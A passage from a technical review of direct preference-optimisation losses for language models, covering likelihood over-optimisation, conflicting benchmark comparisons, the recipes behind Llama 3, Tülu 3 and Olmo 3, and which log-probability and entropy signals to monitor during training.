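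Win probability was highest at middling likelihoods, not at the highest likelihood for preferred responses or the widest gap between preferred and rejected ones. A curve with one bend fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line did. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported a similar finding earlier, with consistent over-optimisation under DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

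Models that gave the preferred responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, and Shi and colleagues think some variety helps with unfamiliar prompts. But models that gave those responses a higher likelihood were more accurate on two sets of trivia questions, which test factual recall. The best likelihood therefore depends on what the developer wants from the model.

These results are mostly correlations. The data points come from different stages of different runs, and a model's distance from its starting point changes along with the likelihood. A more direct test added a likelihood term to DPO and tried four strengths of the term at each of three values of β. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood, and the answers could get worse when it raised the likelihood a lot. This supports the view that a likelihood term affects answer quality by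 changing the likelihood, and that it can raise the likelihood too far.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, report a case in which quality rose while both log-probabilities fell. They trained models in rounds. In each round the current model wrote new instructions and several answers to each, a small ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst answer, and these formed the pair. The two answers were much alike:

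| Source of the pairs | Similarity of the two responses | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (other models) | 0.64 | −361.5 | −461.1 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −107.8 | −110.4 |

Ordinary DPO made the answers steadily longer from round to round. Shen and colleagues changed the loss to take more account of the reference model's own preference:

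L_α-DPO = −log σ( βm − αβ · g_ref )

Here g_ref is the preferred response's log-probability lead under the reference model, and α was between 0.02 and 0.05. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the reference model and PairRM rank the same way. With β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a lead of 20, the weight at the start of training is 0.525 instead of 0.5. Because shorter texts tend to have higher log-probabilities, the loss also gives slightly more weight to pairs whose preferred response is shorter.

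Under this loss the log-probabilities of both answers fell, but the models still improved. Some fall is expected, because answers a model wrote itself must lose probability on average when the model changes. Shen and colleagues then added a likelihood term, averaged over tokens, with a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.5. The combined loss, AIPO, largely stopped the fall and gave better results at the same answer length. Adding the term to ordinary DPO had only a marginal effect.

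AIPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 to 46.2, compared with 38.8 for SPPO with the same ranking model and prompts from the same data set. The comparison somewhat favours AIPO, because Shen and colleagues chose which training round to report by its score on Arena-Hard, one of the three benchmarks they present.

A newer test supports the likelihood term more strongly. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on groups of up to 16 responses per prompt, half labelled good and half bad. They used losses that compare many responses at once. One of these applies the logistic curve to the gap between the average scores of the good and bad responses. They found that adding a likelihood term on the good responses improved the final scores and prevented training from collapsing.

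In their version for a single pair, the term and the log-ratios are averaged per token, and the coefficient is 1. For responses of equal length, the weight ratio then starts at 1 + 2/β. They searched values of β from 2 to 15, over which this starting ratio falls from 2 to 1.13, so the strength of the term depended heavily on β.

The data may explain much of the difference between these results. In the offline runs of Leng and colleagues, several models wrote the responses and a reward model selected the top half as good. In their online runs, the good responses were correct solutions to maths problems. Pang and colleagues also used correct solutions, and adding a likelihood term to DPO turned its weak results on school maths into large gains. Shen and colleagues used the model's own best answers to open-ended instructions, which it could already write and which were good only in comparison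 with its worst ones.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on school maths problems with DPO and 19 alternatives, five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO and SimPO was significantly worse. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback with six methods. Set beside the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the rankings of SimPO and ORPO look almost arbitrary:

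| Comparison | Starting model | Test | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | GSM8K | 49.8 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 83.9 | 85.8 | – |
| Sinha and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MT-Bench | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3 4B Instruct | MT-Bench | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

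Some of the disagreement arises because the loss called "ORPO" in the first row omits the original loss's likelihood term. Even so, a likelihood term alone can hardly explain why Sinha and colleagues saw Llama 3.2 fall from 6.33 to 2.12. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback are far better than a score of 2.12 suggests, so a model that imitated them faithfully would score higher. A training failure, perhaps from an unsuitable learning rate, is more likely.

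Tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3 with plain DPO over a grid of learning rates and values of β. They rated the resulting models with Elo scores, which express how often one model's answers beat another's. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best DPO run scored 176 points above the SFT model, while the worst scored below it. A carefully tuned new loss can therefore easily beat DPO with default settings.

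Good settings don't reliably carry over from one model to another either. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighbouring model sizes. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, the best β for DPO was 0.003 for the 8B chat model and 0.1 for the 7B maths model. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points.

Li used the same learning rate and β = 0.1 throughout, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of at least 2 for SimPO. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a pair whose preferred response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability per token still has a gradient weight of 0.61, compared with 0.38 at β = 2, so training keeps widening the margin on pairs it has already separated. That may have hurt SimPO on the 1.5B model, but it doesn't explain why SimPO ranked first at 7B.

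Li's significance test was also strict. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. With five runs per loss, the experiment could easily miss a real gain of that size.

The results also depend on the starting model. SFT on correct solutions raised Li's 1.5B model from 31.2% to 54.4%, a larger gain than DPO produced. The 7B model already solved 75.8%, and SFT added only 0.6 points, while DPO added 8. SFT helped the smaller model more because it still had much to learn from the solutions. The test also accepted answers only in a fixed format, which distorts these scores. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% under that rule and 62.9% under a looser one.

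On chat tests, judges tend to favour long answers. When Shen and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own, the average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 8.8 points but the length-corrected rate by only 2.9, so reporting the plain rate alone would make the gain look three times as large. The choice of judge seems to matter less, except for the smallest models. Two judge models ranked Mahadik and colleagues' settings almost identically (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98) from 1.7 billion parameters up, but disagreed at 0.6 billion. Even where the two judges agree, they could share a bias.

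Even with the same loss, the best settings can depend on the test. Mahadik and colleagues found that the 4B model scored better on chat tests with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but better on average across fixed tests such as GSM8K and ARC with a rate five times as high.

Comparisons also rarely report the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the reference model, and Li measured accuracy. These measures can be used to rank the losses, but they don't show whether a method did better because it kept the preferred response likely.

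### What released models use

The developers of several well-known open models kept DPO and made small changes to it. Meta added a likelihood term for Llama 3 (2024), as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4. According to Shi and colleagues, the term is meant to preserve the desired format and keep the preferred response's log-probability from dropping. Meta reports using β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.2 for the likelihood term. Meta also removed special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so DPO pushes their likelihood both up and down, which Meta linked to answers that repeated themselves or ended abruptly.

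The effect of a coefficient of 0.2 depends on whether the term averages or sums over tokens. For a 200-token response, the weight ratio starts at 1.02 with averaging and at 5 with summing.

The Allen Institute for AI used a length-normalised form of DPO for Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), without a likelihood term:

L = −log σ( β · [ℓ_w/n_w − ℓ_l/n_l] )

Here ℓ is a response's log-ratio and n is its number of tokens. As in SimPO, the weight ratio is n_l/n_w, but this loss keeps the reference model. The loss is meant to reduce the bias towards long answers. Tülu 3 used β = 5. For two 200-token responses, this is equivalent to an ordinary DPO β of 5/200, or 0.025, which is a quarter of Meta's value of 0.1.

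Olmo 3's developers also followed the approach of Geng and colleagues, using a large Qwen3 model to write the preferred responses and a very small one to write the rejected responses. Hugging Face made similar pairs for the reasoning mode of SmolLM3 (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, but trained with anchored preference optimisation, which it considered more stable than DPO.

These recipes show that a likelihood term, length normalisation and a pointwise loss can each be used to train a successful model. They are weak evidence about which is best, because the models also differ in size, data and every other stage of training.

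### What to record during training

The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to quality. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest held-out loss for each model size, the choice was on average 62% of the way from the best chat score to the worst. For the 0.6B model it was the worst setting of all. Developers therefore need to record more than the loss:

- the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected responses, separately, on both training pairs and held-out pairs
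- the margin, and the average change per token for each response
- the model's own answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, with their length and a score for the task
- the entropy and the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens

Many training programs, including TRL, plot β times the log-ratio and label it a reward. A value of −0.3 means that the log-probability has fallen by 3 if β is 0.1, but by 100 if β is 0.003. Dividing the plotted value by β makes runs with different β comparable.

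Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and Shi and colleagues propose it as a warning sign. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first belongs to the preferred response. As training lowers the first and raises the second, the probabilities may pass through 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and end at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Entropy rises from 0.92 bits to 1.37 and then falls back to 0.92, while the preferred token becomes less likely throughout. In Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs, answers often began to get worse when entropy began to fall.

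Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training early when these signals appear, or using them to adjust the strength of the likelihood term during training.

The log-probability curves usually show one of three patterns. In one, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls, which is what most of these losses are designed to do, but the rise may come from memorisation. If the log-probability of preferred responses rises by 20 on the training pairs and not at all on held-out pairs, the model is memorising particular texts. Fewer passes through the data or a weaker likelihood term should help.

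When the likelihoods of both responses fall and the margin widens, the developer has to check what the model now writes. A modest fall is normal for responses sampled from the model itself, and if the new answers are at least as good as before, there is no reason to raise the likelihood. If the model gives wrong solutions, repeats phrases or refuses fewer unsafe requests, the training should change. Lowering the learning rate is the easiest remedy to try. If the preferred responses are correct solutions or expert answers, adding a loss term that raises their likelihood is a reasonable next step. For pairs of near-identical responses, such as two refusals, filtering the data worked better in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

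When the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected responses rise, the likelihood term may be too strong, or the preferred response may have a much larger gradient than the rejected one. This can be harmless if the rejected responses are merely second-best. If they are unsafe or wrong, the developer should lower the likelihood term's coefficient or stop training, even if the margin is still growing, and test how often the model now produces such answers. Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after 20% to 30% of training were useful for predicting the final ranking of settings, so a developer can run these checks early and abandon a bad run.
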